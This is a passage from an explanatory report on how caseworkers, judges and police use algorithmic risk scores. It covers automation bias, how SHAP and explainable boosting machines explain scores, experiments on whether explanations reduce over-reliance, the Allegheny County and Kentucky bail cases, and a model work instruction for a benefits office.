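There is little evidence so far that such displays prevent over-reliance. One of the ordinary designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested told participants how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, and it did no better than the design without this message. General warnings, which don't identify the cases in which the aid is wrong, may be weaker still. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified images of cells with a simulated aid that was consistently wrong about one type. They misclassified 32% of those images if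 they had received information about possible errors and 35% if they hadn't, compared with 4% for people who worked without the aid. In the second phase of the experiment, the gap between the informed and uninformed groups was wider, at 15% and 24%.

### A choice for a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office receives 2,000 applications a month and can investigate 100. Caseworkers have to process all 2,000 anyway, and should do this without seeing a score. Any caseworker can refer an application that looks wrong, which gives the office some protection against problems the model misses.

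The software then fills the 100 places with the 60 highest-scoring applications, 20 referrals from caseworkers and 20 applications drawn at random from the rest. It shuffles the applications and removes the scores and referral notes. Investigators know these proportions, including that only 60% of the applications they see were selected for their high scores.

Suppose that 40% of the applications chosen by the model or by caseworkers justify a full investigation, and 5% of those chosen at random do. The office will find 33 such applications a month (24 from the model, eight from referrals and one at random), compared with 40 without the random draw. It will also examine 19 randomly chosen people who have done nothing wrong. To keep that burden small, all 100 cases start with the same check of documents already on file. Nobody requests bank records or visits a home until an investigator has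 written down a specific discrepancy.

The investigator records a first judgement on whether to close the case or take it further, and the evidence for it. A supervisor sees the score only after that, and the investigator never sees it. On the same assumptions, investigators would close 36 of the 60 cases the model selected. The supervisor would reread those 36 files, fewer than two per working day, and could reopen a case only by citing something in the file, not the score. The supervisor should also reread a few cases in which the investigator's judgement matched the model's result, because both may be wrong.

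The supervisor's screen shows a band with its track record, such as "about 40 of 100 past files in this band justified an investigation", and the number of files that figure is based on. It does not show a rank, a red label or a recommended action.

If the office halved the random draw and let the model choose the ten freed places, it would find three or four more applications a month that justify investigation. But the model would then have chosen 70% of the pile, and investigators would have more reason to assume that the model had flagged any given file.

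## Showing which features drove the score

The supervisor in that benefits office can see how often past files in a score band justified an investigation, but not why a particular file is in the band. Many agencies therefore add a display of how much each feature influenced the score, as Amsterdam did for both of its tools. The usual argument for these displays is that officials who can see the reasons for a score can make a considered decision about it, instead of having to accept or reject a number. Experiments support this argument under some conditions, but casework often doesn't meet them.

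### How SHAP divides a score among features

In a model with thousands of interacting weights, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so no single number in the model gives its influence. SHAP, which the computer scientists Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, measures that influence with the *Shapley value*. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. SHAP applies the same rule to a prediction, with features in place of group members.

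Suppose a housing department uses a model to estimate the probability that a reported flat is an illegal holiday rental. The model uses only two features: the number of earlier reports about the address (A) and the number of people registered there (B). With neither feature known, the prediction is 0.20, the average for all reports. For one flat, the prediction is 0.40 with A alone, 0.30 with B alone and 0.60 with both.

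Together the two features raise the prediction by 0.40. How much of this rise belongs to A depends on whether A comes before or after B, so the Shapley value takes the average over both orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
| B, then A | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The earlier reports (A) get 0.25 and the registered residents (B) get 0.15, which add up to the rise of 0.40 in the risk score. A typical display would show a long bar for the earlier reports and a shorter one for the registered residents.

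For a model with *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that doesn't contain *i*, including the empty set. *v(S)* is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known, so the last bracket is the amount *i* adds to that prediction. |S| is the number of features in *S*, and the exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two features, that share is always one half, which gives the averages in the table.

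A model usually can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP software fills the gap with values from a sample of other cases and averages the predictions. The bars therefore depend on the sample. For example, a flat's bars will differ depending on whether the developers compare it with all reported flats or only with those where inspectors found a violation.

The number of sets also doubles with every added feature. Smart Check's 15 features form 32,768 sets, and the 461 features of one Colorado child-protection model form a 139-digit number of sets. Software avoids evaluating every set by using shortcuts that exist for some types of model, or by estimating the values from a sample of sets.

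When a caseworker finds a wrong record, the software should recalculate the score from the corrected one. A caseworker who subtracts the record's bar from the score may get the wrong number. Suppose the earlier reports turn out to concern the flat next door. Subtracting A's 0.25 leaves 0.35, but the prediction with only B known is 0.30, and the prediction with the correct number of reports may differ from both.

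### A score that is already a sum

An *explainable boosting machine*, the type of model Amsterdam chose for Smart Check, doesn't need a separate method to explain it. Its score is a starting value plus an amount for each feature, and sometimes amounts for pairs of features. The model converts this total into a probability the same way logistic regression does. During training, the software works out the amounts by making many small corrections, one feature at a time.

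Suppose a welfare model of this type starts at −2. One address on file adds nothing, two add 0.3, and three or more add 0.9. Having few assets subtracts 0.3. An applicant with three addresses and few assets has a total of −1.4, which converts to a probability of about 20%. The same applicant with one address would have a total of −2.3, or about 9%.

A manager can read all these amounts before anyone uses the tool and ask why a third address counts for so much more than a second. A random forest, like the one used in Amsterdam's rental tool, has no such list. SHAP explains one prediction at a time, so the manager would have to collect the bars from many cases to get a similar overview.

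SHAP can also hide the effect of a combination. In the rental example, A alone adds 0.20 and B alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.40. The extra 0.10 comes from having both, and SHAP gives half of it to each feature. A caseworker can't tell from the two bars that the combination mattered. An explainable boosting machine can list the pair as a separate item, if its developers allow pairs.

### What the bars reveal and what they leave out

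A feature display is most useful when a record is wrong or out of date. If the longest bar is for "no registered residents", but the inspector knows that a family registered at the flat last week, the score deserves little weight. A display can also correct false beliefs about the model, such as the belief in Douglas County that parents' criminal records raised the score.

Sometimes the bars show that a score depended on a feature that makes no sense as a reason. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed and tested a SHAP display with child-protection staff in Larimer County, Colorado. One participant noticed that missing birth dates for two parents had considerably lowered a child's score, and described this as something "I can't imagine is protective." The county may hold less data on families it has rarely dealt with, and those families may also have had fewer children removed.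 If so, the missing dates would help predict removal without making any child safer.

The word "protective" can mislead in another way. In the researchers' example display, two earlier reports about a child lowered the score because the average child in the data had more. A caseworker who sees these reports listed as a protective factor might think they are a good sign, when the number is only lower than average.

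The bars don't show causes either. The Larimer staff wanted to know what they could change about a child's situation to reduce the risk, but the model's scores were based only on which features tend to occur with removal from home. If a third address raises a claimant's score, that doesn't mean moving house leads people to commit fraud.

Facts the model never received have no bar. In the Colorado counties, these include everything in the new report, such as an allegation that a small child was left alone overnight. A caseworker who looks only at the bars will miss the most important part of the case.

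Most importantly, the bars don't show whether the score is right. In the rental example, A gets 0.25 and B gets 0.15 whether the flat is rented to tourists or a family lives there.

### Reviewers who got no reasons

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used the risk model behind the childcare benefits scandal to score applications for the benefit, and an official reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why an application had scored high.

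An official who sees only the score can't tell whether it reflects a missing document, an unusual income or the applicant's nationality. They can check the whole application without knowing what to look for, or assume the score points to a real problem, but neither lets them question the score itself.

A display of the features behind each score would have shown the officials that lacking Dutch nationality counted against an applicant. Some might have objected, but an official who already suspected foreign applicants might have felt vindicated. The authority's managers and lawyers could have found the problem without such a display by reading the list of features before the model went into use. The display also wouldn't have changed the practice of reclaiming large sums from families over minor mistakes.

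### What staff like and what they trust

Before building their display, Zytek and colleagues watched three teams, 19 Larimer staff in all, decide past referrals again with only the score to help them. The teams tended to ignore scores that contradicted their intuition. One team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately.

The researchers then drew up five possible displays. Staff liked the SHAP bars best. They objected to a display of similar past cases because deciding a case by its resemblance to old ones could introduce bias. They thought general information about the model was better suited to training, and a tool for asking "what if" questions to supervision.

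In the final test, 13 staff completed 73 case analyses. They rated the bars as helpful in 91.8% of these, compared with 16.4% for the "what if" tool and 20.5% for charts of past children with the same score. These ratings measure satisfaction. The researchers did not measure the quality of the decisions, and they had no real outcomes to compare them with because they had generated the feature values artificially to protect families' privacy. One of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, had also led the development of the county's model.

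Staff's reasons for trusting a score are less reassuring than the ratings. The most common reason, in 10 of 56 written answers, was that the score agreed with their intuition. Another five answers mentioned the number of factors on the screen (for example, "Very few risk factors"). But that number depends partly on how the developers set up the display. The first version listed all of the factors in the model, more than 400, and the revised version shows ten unless the user asks for more.

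Experience also seems to affect how much people rely on the score. Zytek and colleagues had first tried the tool on 12 data and social scientists with no background in child protection. These participants reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the child-protection staff. One admitted that they had no idea what was going on in a case and deferred to the model completely. An agency that tests a display only on its most experienced staff may therefore underestimate how much new recruits will rely on the score.

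Police officers in the Netherlands also placed more trust in advice that agreed with them. For *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 officers up to three invented incidents in 2021: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each one, officers had to choose between two places to intercept the suspects, and they received a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had first interviewed other officers to find out which place most would consider sensible. Some participants also saw a short explanation for the recommendation, for example that robbers often escape by the motorway.

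Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that fitted police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice that went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice more when it matched their judgement (p = 0.003), but the effect of the explanation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). The 95% confidence interval for the explanation's effect runs from a loss of about 0.1 points to a gain of 0.4, so a small effect is still possible.

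Neither place was known to be the right answer, so the experiment couldn't measure over-reliance. It also tested a written reason, not feature bars. Still, a written reason should be easier to use, because an officer can compare a sentence about escape routes with their own experience. If it barely changed officers' trust in advice they disagreed with, feature bars are unlikely to do much better. Feature bars would probably also fail to make officers question wrong advice they agreed with.

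Members of the public may react differently. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that explanations of any kind made citizens trust the recommendations more. They suggest that people may value the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. Agencies have good reasons to explain their decisions to citizens, but the same reaction would be harmful in caseworkers, because trusting a score more simply because it comes with an explanation would lead them to follow more wrong scores as well as more right ones.

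### Catching wrong advice

*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing whether explanations help people catch mistakes in government decisions. Participants decided 30 applications for asylum or residence in the Netherlands. They worked without advice, with a recommendation from a machine-learning model that also gave its level of certainty, or with a recommendation from written rules they could read. Half the recommendations were wrong. The table shows the average number of correct decisions out of 30.

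| | No advice | Machine learning | Readable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| More experienced | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

The researchers conclude that understandable algorithms help people find mistakes. But the participants were mostly master's students, because the researchers couldn't recruit enough officials. They counted international students as experienced because those students had once applied for a Dutch visa. The advantage of readable rules over machine learning was 1.15 cases in 30. Judging by the published variances, that is roughly two standard errors, which is borderline with three groups to compare.

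It is also unclear why people with the machine-learning advice did better than people without any, since a yes-or-no recommendation that is wrong half the time is no more accurate than a coin toss. The certainty figure may have helped, or people may have improved with practice. The readable rules had the further advantage of setting out the law in a form that participants could apply themselves, so the experiment is better evidence for giving caseworkers clear rules than for giving them feature bars.

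It is fairer to show everyone the same predictions and vary only how much of the model they can see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) did this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the predicted price, but only some could also see the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

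People who could see the weights of a two-feature model of apartment prices were better at guessing its predictions, but this didn't improve their own price estimates. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of an eight-feature model, even though everyone would have done better on average by adopting the predicted price.

The researchers had also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices typical of the whole United States. This is surprising because the weight for bathrooms, which was on the screen, showed why the price was too high.

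Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Their other two experiments fit that explanation. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could then see the weights did no worse than the others. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that this apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the weights again did worse than people who couldn't. The warning improved people's estimates, and those who saw it did not differ significantly by whether they could see the weights.

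The third experiment is weaker evidence about distraction, because it also changed which of their earlier guesses people could see when they made the final estimate. The warning is more useful to an agency, because it identified the case that needed attention. General messages about AI error seem to do little. Software can give a similar warning when a case looks unlike those the model was trained on, but it will miss wrong scores on cases that look ordinary, whereas the researchers had chosen an apartment they knew the model would get wrong.

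### When checking becomes easier

Explanations reduced over-reliance in experiments with mazes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked 731 online workers to find the way out of mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

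In small and medium-sized mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people followed wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares on each side, it reduced over-reliance. The researchers attribute this to effort. Anyone can solve a small maze without help, but in a large one, checking whether the highlighted route hits a wall is far easier than finding the exit.

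They then varied how hard the explanation was to check. When the AI gave its route in words, such as "left, up, right", people followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who had no explanation. When the display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody followed a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may be above zero, but people find it easy to reject advice they can see is wrong.

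Participants also followed fewer wrong suggestions in the large mazes when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results may show why explanations have disappointed in other experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in several of those experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Working through 40 pages of case notes is like solving a large maze, so a good explanation ought to help a caseworker.

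A highlighted route that goes through a wall proves that the suggestion is wrong, but checking a feature bar gives no such proof. For example, a caseworker may confirm that an applicant really had three addresses and still not know whether the applicant is hiding income.

Suppose 40 of an office's 100 flagged applications don't deserve investigation. In five of those 40, the model used a wrong record. A caseworker who correctly checks the data behind every bar will find those five errors. The other 35 applications have accurate data and an innocent explanation, such as a divorce that led to several moves. The caseworker can find that explanation only in the rest of the file or by asking the applicant.

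### Conditions for a considered decision

Researchers studying law enforcement increasingly ask when explanations help. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) propose that the value of an explanation depends on the official, the task and the organisation. Ideally, they write, it gives an official grounds to follow a recommendation, reject it or cross-check it. Feature bars are best suited to cross-checking because they can show an official which information to check, but they rarely justify following or rejecting a score on their own.

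*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system. Showing officials which features drove a score belongs to the second group. An applicant who moved three times for an innocent reason needs an official who considers the evidence, so an agency that only shows the features has left out the more important remedy.

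A display is more likely to lead to that kind of consideration if the caseworker can check each bar in seconds, so a link to the underlying record matters more than the bar's exact length. A caseworker can't check "Residential instability: +0.9", but if the label reads "Three addresses since January, municipal register, updated 4 March" and links to the entry, they can see whether the record is wrong and whether the file explains the address changes.

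The display should also be short and use the caseworkers' own terms. Zytek and colleagues replaced labels such as "child has siblings: false" with plain statements such as "child does not have siblings". They also merged overlapping features into one row by adding up their contributions. Before this, a child's age could appear to matter a great deal in one row and not at all in another, because the model had one feature for exact age and several for age groups. Even their default of ten factors may be too many. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw all eight weights of the larger model made the worst price estimates of anyone who had a model's help.

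Timing also matters. In the apartment experiments, seeing the weights did no measurable harm to people who had already made their own estimates. Caseworkers who have read the file and recorded a judgement can use the bars to look for something they missed, whereas those who see the bars first may only look for evidence that supports what they show.

Caseworkers also need time and an incentive to check scores. An agency can't pay them 50 cents for every correct decision, but it can allow time for checking in their workload and ask for reasons when they accept a score, not only when they reject one. Otherwise, staff may not use even a well-designed display, as reportedly happened with Smart Check.

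In the benefits office described earlier, investigators shouldn't see the bars, because the bars would reveal that the model selected the file. The supervisor could look at them after rereading a file that an investigator had closed. Suppose the longest bar is for the applicant's three addresses. If the investigator's notes show that the applicant was staying with relatives after leaving a violent partner, that explains the addresses, so the supervisor can leave the case closed. If the longest bar is instead for a second bank account that the notes don't mention, the supervisor has a specific document to look for.

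Feature influence may be even more useful to the people who build and manage a tool. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments their model would misprice because they had seen its weights, including how much it added for each bathroom. An agency can check a tool's weights in the same way before using it, and can later add up the bars from thousands of cases. A developer who finds that missing birth dates lower scores throughout the county can correct the model, while a caseworker who sees one odd bar for a missing birth date can only disregard it.

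## Writing the work instruction

A caseworker who notices an odd bar in the chart of features behind a risk score needs to know whether they may disregard the score, what to write down and whom to tell. An agency can answer these questions in a work instruction or leave them to staff. American courts mostly leave them to the officials who use the scores. According to *Judging Risk*, a California Law Review article on how judges use risk scores, states have made the scores advisory, and criminal justice has essentially no regulations on how officials should use them.

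An agency's written instructions can still leave open the hardest part, which is how much weight to give the score. Douglas County told its child-protection teams to discuss a report first and then take the score into account. This set the order, but a team could comply either by glancing at the score or by reversing its decision because of it.

### What the instruction has to settle

In Allegheny County, hotline staff had to work out most of this for themselves. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors who had used the county's tool for up to five years. Most knew very little about how it worked, though they remembered some training on how to run it and view the score. The county had deliberately told them little about the model so that they couldn't enter data selectively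 to get the score they wanted.

Staff had to guess what raised or lowered a score. Some bet on what score a family would get, and others ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Many of their guesses were roughly right. But some staff thought that more people in a report always meant a higher score, when additional children lowered it. Some also thought that welfare records raised the score, although the county had removed them from the model in November 2018.

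Secrecy didn't prevent selective data entry either. One participant was reluctant "to go super crazy on allegations" when recording them, for fear of raising the score unfairly. A list of the features, without their exact weights, would correct many of these beliefs and reveal little that staff aren't already trying to find out.

The instruction also has to state what the score predicts. Allegheny's score estimated the risk of removal from home within two years, while the screeners wanted to know whether a child was in danger now. Some thought the score had no bearing on that decision. Others were willing to consider long-term risk but didn't know how to weigh it alongside immediate danger. Scores between about 10 and 14 puzzled screeners most and were generally disregarded. An instruction could state that a high score is a reason to reread the family's history but is not evidence for the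 new allegation, and that a middling score calls for no change of plan.

Next come the checks to make before acting on a score, and the reasons that justify departing from it. The screeners' own overrides suggest three kinds of reason:

- **A record doesn't belong in the case.** One high score seemed to come mainly from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child.
- **The model lacks an important fact.** Staff investigated one low-scoring report because of a relative who was visiting the child, whom the tool didn't know about.
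- **The data is accurate but has another explanation.** Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, and each report can push the score up.

A fourth kind of reason for departing from a score is a disagreement about aims, as when Virginia judges gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores implied. An agency should decide whether officials may depart from scores for such reasons, because otherwise the answer will depend on which official handles the case.

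Finally, the instruction has to state who may override the score, what the agency records, and who deals with faults. One Allegheny supervisor ran the tool several times on the same referral and saw the score fall from 14 to 7, with no apparent change in the data. Staff could report such problems in a text box, but some said they only got replies justifying the score, and a few had stopped reporting.

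### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so parts of a family's history were missing from the calculation. Staff saw the resulting scores without knowing that they were wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this error to study whether people notice bad scores in real cases. They published their results as *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* in 2020 and a longer version with a different method in 2022.

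The 2022 version covers 10,946 referrals up to December 2017 in which staff saw a score and were free to decide. The researchers recalculated each score and compared it with the one on the screen. Of the displayed scores, 22% matched exactly, 53% were too low and 24% were too high. Most errors were small, and some arose only because people's roles in a case had changed since the first calculation.

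The tool also flagged referrals in which a child scored at least 18 for risk of removal. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged referral. According to the recalculated scores, the tool should have flagged 2,849 referrals, but it didn't flag 1,958 of them.

Staff investigated these high-risk referrals at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. More generally, when the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher than for referrals with the same recalculated score that was displayed correctly. Those investigations were more likely to lead to services for the family or to reopen an earlier case. The screeners had evidently found signs of risk that the displayed score did not reflect.

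They could do this because they could hear the caller and open the original records, which were still correct. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* raises the possibility that newer staff would do less well. The lesson for a work instruction is to have staff check the records before they act on the score.

The result is encouraging, but a screener who ignored every score would also have avoided the tool's mistakes. There is some evidence that staff didn't ignore the scores. After the tool was introduced, the investigation rate for referrals that deserved a flag rose from 65% to 77%, while the rate for the others fell from 61% to 49%. However, the fault didn't affect referrals at random, and the researchers couldn't observe what screeners were thinking.

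The evidence on wrongly displayed flags is less reassuring, because it suggests that staff followed some of them. When a flag appeared by mistake, the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high as without it (p = 0.02), and investigations of such referrals seemed less likely to lead to services. But this evidence covers only 41 referrals, and the difference in investigations was not significant at the 0.01 level the researchers had set. The 2020 version concluded that staff departed from wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval.

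The flag both signaled greater danger and required an extra step from anyone who disagreed. This comparison couldn't have separated the two effects, even with thousands of wrong flags. It is therefore only weak evidence that requiring approval encourages people to follow a wrong score.

Staff also kept the racial gap in investigations from widening. Before the tool, they investigated 68% of referrals involving Black children and 59% of other referrals. Afterwards, they investigated 62% and 53%, so the gap stayed at nine points. It would have been 15 points if the county had simply investigated the referrals with the highest displayed scores. The researchers found no sign that staff followed the score more readily for one group than for the other. The gap was smaller because staff used other information.

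Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports a larger benefit, finding that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk referrals from 10.6% to 1.8%. Those referrals are only part of the total, so both findings may be correct, but the county has an interest in presenting its own tool favourably.

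### Pressure to agree with the score

By the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, staff who overrode a high-risk flag had to explain why in writing. The designers intended this to make staff slow down and reflect. Staff found it tedious, and some may have accepted flags to avoid the extra work.

The larger problem was how managers handled overrides. An analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. Staff didn't know whether there was an acceptable rate, but in some months they felt they had exceeded it. Some said they occasionally followed the score against their own judgement. As one supervisor put it, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

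The pressure also seems to have affected decisions that needed no written reason. One screener had said the score never changed her recommendation, but a researcher later watched her change one from closing a report to investigating it. She said "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the level for a mandatory flag. An instruction that staff may use their own judgement will have little effect if managers appear to count only the times staff use it.

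This evidence comes from 13 people in one office, and it is more reliable about what they felt than about how often they gave in. The county's 2019 figures show that supervisors often rejected the "investigate" default. But staff also told Kawakami and colleagues that they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, partly because they no longer believed their objections would improve it.

### Kentucky's release default

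Kentucky applied a similar rule to judges, with a default that favoured the person being assessed. When someone is arrested there, a court employee calculates a risk score and usually phones a judge, who decides within minutes whether the person must post money to leave jail. From 8 June 2011 a state law, House Bill 463, recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk. Judges who disagreed had to give a reason.

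Judges already heard defendants' risk levels before the law took effect, and the levels were calculated the same way afterward. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could therefore study the effect of adding a recommendation to risk levels that judges already knew. She analyzed about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as the comparison group. Release without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or roughly 50%, for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

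That is a large effect, but far short of general compliance. The recommendation applied to about 90% of cases, whereas judges had previously set no money bail in only 32%. American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the median judge still overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. This increase is smaller than Albright's partly because the release figure also includes defendants who paid bail.

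The change also faded. Release without bail initially rose by 13 points, but more than half of that rise had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept's (2020) report on a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson. Albright's data end in mid-2013, so her estimate covers only the first two years.

Giving a reason took almost no effort, since a judge could set money bail by saying "flight risk" over the phone. An agency that asks for reasons but accepts a stock phrase shouldn't expect much reflection. The law introduced the default and the requirement to give reasons at the same time, so the requirement may not have caused the initial change.

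Albright favors the explanation that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a violent crime, the judge could point out that state lawmakers had recommended release. Her results fit this account, though she didn't measure judges' fear of criticism directly. Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* and also found that they used the scores strategically, to manage competing pressures.

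This explanation suggests using work instructions to protect caseworkers, whether or not the instructions improve accuracy. An instruction can list the checks a caseworker must make before closing a flagged case and state that the agency will defend anyone who made them, even if the case later turns out badly. A caseworker who carefully overrides the score would then be as well protected as one who follows it.

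Albright found that the Kentucky default helped Black defendants less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a Kentucky Law Journal article, similarly reports that moderate-risk Black defendants were less likely to be released than white defendants at the same level. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, an earlier version of Albright's research also found that individual judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black.

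A rule that applies to every case can therefore increase inequality if officials depart from it unevenly. Requiring officials to give a reason didn't prevent this in Kentucky, where each claim of "flight risk" may have seemed plausible on its own.

### Whose decision needs a reason

An agency can ask caseworkers to justify only overrides, every decision, or only decisions to act on a flag. The table shows when a benefits caseworker would have to write a justification under each rule.

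| Application | Overrides only | Every decision | Acting on a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and the caseworker investigates | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flagged, but the caseworker closes it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Not flagged, but the caseworker investigates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Not flagged, and the caseworker closes it | No | Yes | No |

If caseworkers must give reasons only when they override the score, following it is always less work. Suppose a tired caseworker who wants to avoid writing has ten doubtful flagged applications, four of which justify an investigation. Under this rule, they will investigate all ten, six of them needlessly. If they must instead give reasons only when they act on a flag, they will close all ten and miss four real problems. Neither rule makes the caseworker more careful, but the resulting mistakes affect different people.

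There is a serious argument for making overrides harder. Slobogin (2023), in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, proposes that in most circumstances a well-validated score should dictate whether a defendant stays in jail before trial, because it is likely to be more accurate than a judge. He expects this to reduce detention considerably. If he is right about the accuracy, making overrides harder would prevent more mistakes than it causes.

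A state that wants people released by default may do better to make release automatic than to require officials to give reasons for detaining someone. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. The programme cut their total hours in detention by 43%. Failures to appear in court rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the rise in new arrests was small and not statistically significant.

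Both arguments concern defaults that keep people out of jail, whereas following a fraud flag exposes the applicant to an investigation. An office would therefore need strong evidence that the score is accurate before making it harder for staff to reject a flag than to accept it.

If officials must give reasons for every decision, agreeing with the score no longer saves them work. This requirement also fits the evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to account for their decisions. But if each reason takes three minutes to write, an office that receives 2,000 applications a month would spend 100 hours a month on them, and staff under that pressure would soon paste in stock phrases. Limiting the rule to the 100 applications that go to investigators would reduce this to five hours.

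A benefits office would probably do best to combine two rules. Investigators write one line for every file, naming the documents that support their decision. They also need a specific discrepancy before any intrusive step, as the office already requires, whether or not the model flagged the application. The extra work then depends on how much the next step could harm the applicant, not on whether the investigator disagrees with the model.

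In child protection, wrongly closing a call can be the more dangerous mistake, so staff should give the fuller explanation when they close a call, whatever the score. But this makes investigating the easier choice, and needless investigations harm families and take up staff time. One Allegheny screener thought the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if staff always followed the tool. An agency with this rule has to monitor its total number of investigations.

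None of these studies compared the three rules directly. Evidence from Allegheny County suggests that an unequal burden can push staff towards the score, especially when managers count overrides. Evidence from Kentucky suggests that a weak requirement leaves officials largely free to do as they like. Neither shows how caseworkers would behave if they had to justify accepting a flag.

Requiring approval for overrides raises the same problem as requiring reasons for them, because it makes disagreement slower and more visible. A supervisor can instead review decisions afterwards, including some where the caseworker followed the score. In urgent cases, the caseworker should be able to act at once and have the decision reviewed later.

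### Warning staff in writing

Many agencies would also include a sentence telling staff not to rely too heavily on the score. The studies in Allegheny County, Kentucky and Colorado provide no evidence that such a written warning works, because none of them compared staff who had received one with staff who hadn't.

Outside government, the cell-image experiment described earlier did make this comparison, and the warning made only a small difference at first.

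A warning takes almost no effort to include and does little harm, as long as the agency doesn't count it as a safeguard. It will probably be more useful if it names the circumstances in which the score tends to be wrong. An investigator can act on "Check whether an address change followed a separation", but not on "Be aware of automation bias".

### A model instruction for the benefits office

The instruction below is for the invented benefits office described earlier, where investigators receive a shuffled mix of files that were selected by the model, referred or picked at random. Only the supervisor sees the score, so investigators can't simply agree with it.

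| Instruction | Basis |
|---|---|
| **1. Meaning.** The score estimates how likely an application is to justify an investigation. It is not evidence against the applicant. About 60 of every 100 applications that the model selects need no full investigation. | Kawakami and colleagues found staff unsure what their score meant for their decision. The effect of this wording is untested. |
| **2. Referrals.** Caseworkers may refer any application that looks wrong, and should name the document that concerns them. | People using automated aids miss problems that the aid doesn't announce. This remedy is untested. |
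| **3. First judgement.** Investigators read the documents on file and record whether to close the case or continue. They do not ask how the software selected it. | In experiments, lay people judged better before they saw wrong advice. Untested on caseworkers. |
| **4. Reasons.** Investigators write one line for every decision, naming the documents that support it. "Suspicious" and "nothing found" are not enough. | Accountability has reduced automation bias in experiments, and Kentucky judges could override with a stock phrase. This rule is untested. |
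| **5. Intrusive steps.** Nobody requests bank records or visits a home without first recording a specific discrepancy. | Untested. |
| **6. Supervisor's review.** The supervisor opens the score only after step 3, then rereads every model-selected file that the investigator closed and a sample of those in which the judgement and the score agree. | In face-matching experiments, a check triggered only by disagreement missed errors that the person and the computer shared. Untested in benefits work. |
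| **7. Departing from the score.** Good reasons include a wrong or outdated record, a relevant fact that the model lacks, and an innocent explanation supported by the file. An applicant's name, nationality or neighbourhood is not a reason. | Allegheny screeners used reasons of the first three kinds. The list itself is untested. |
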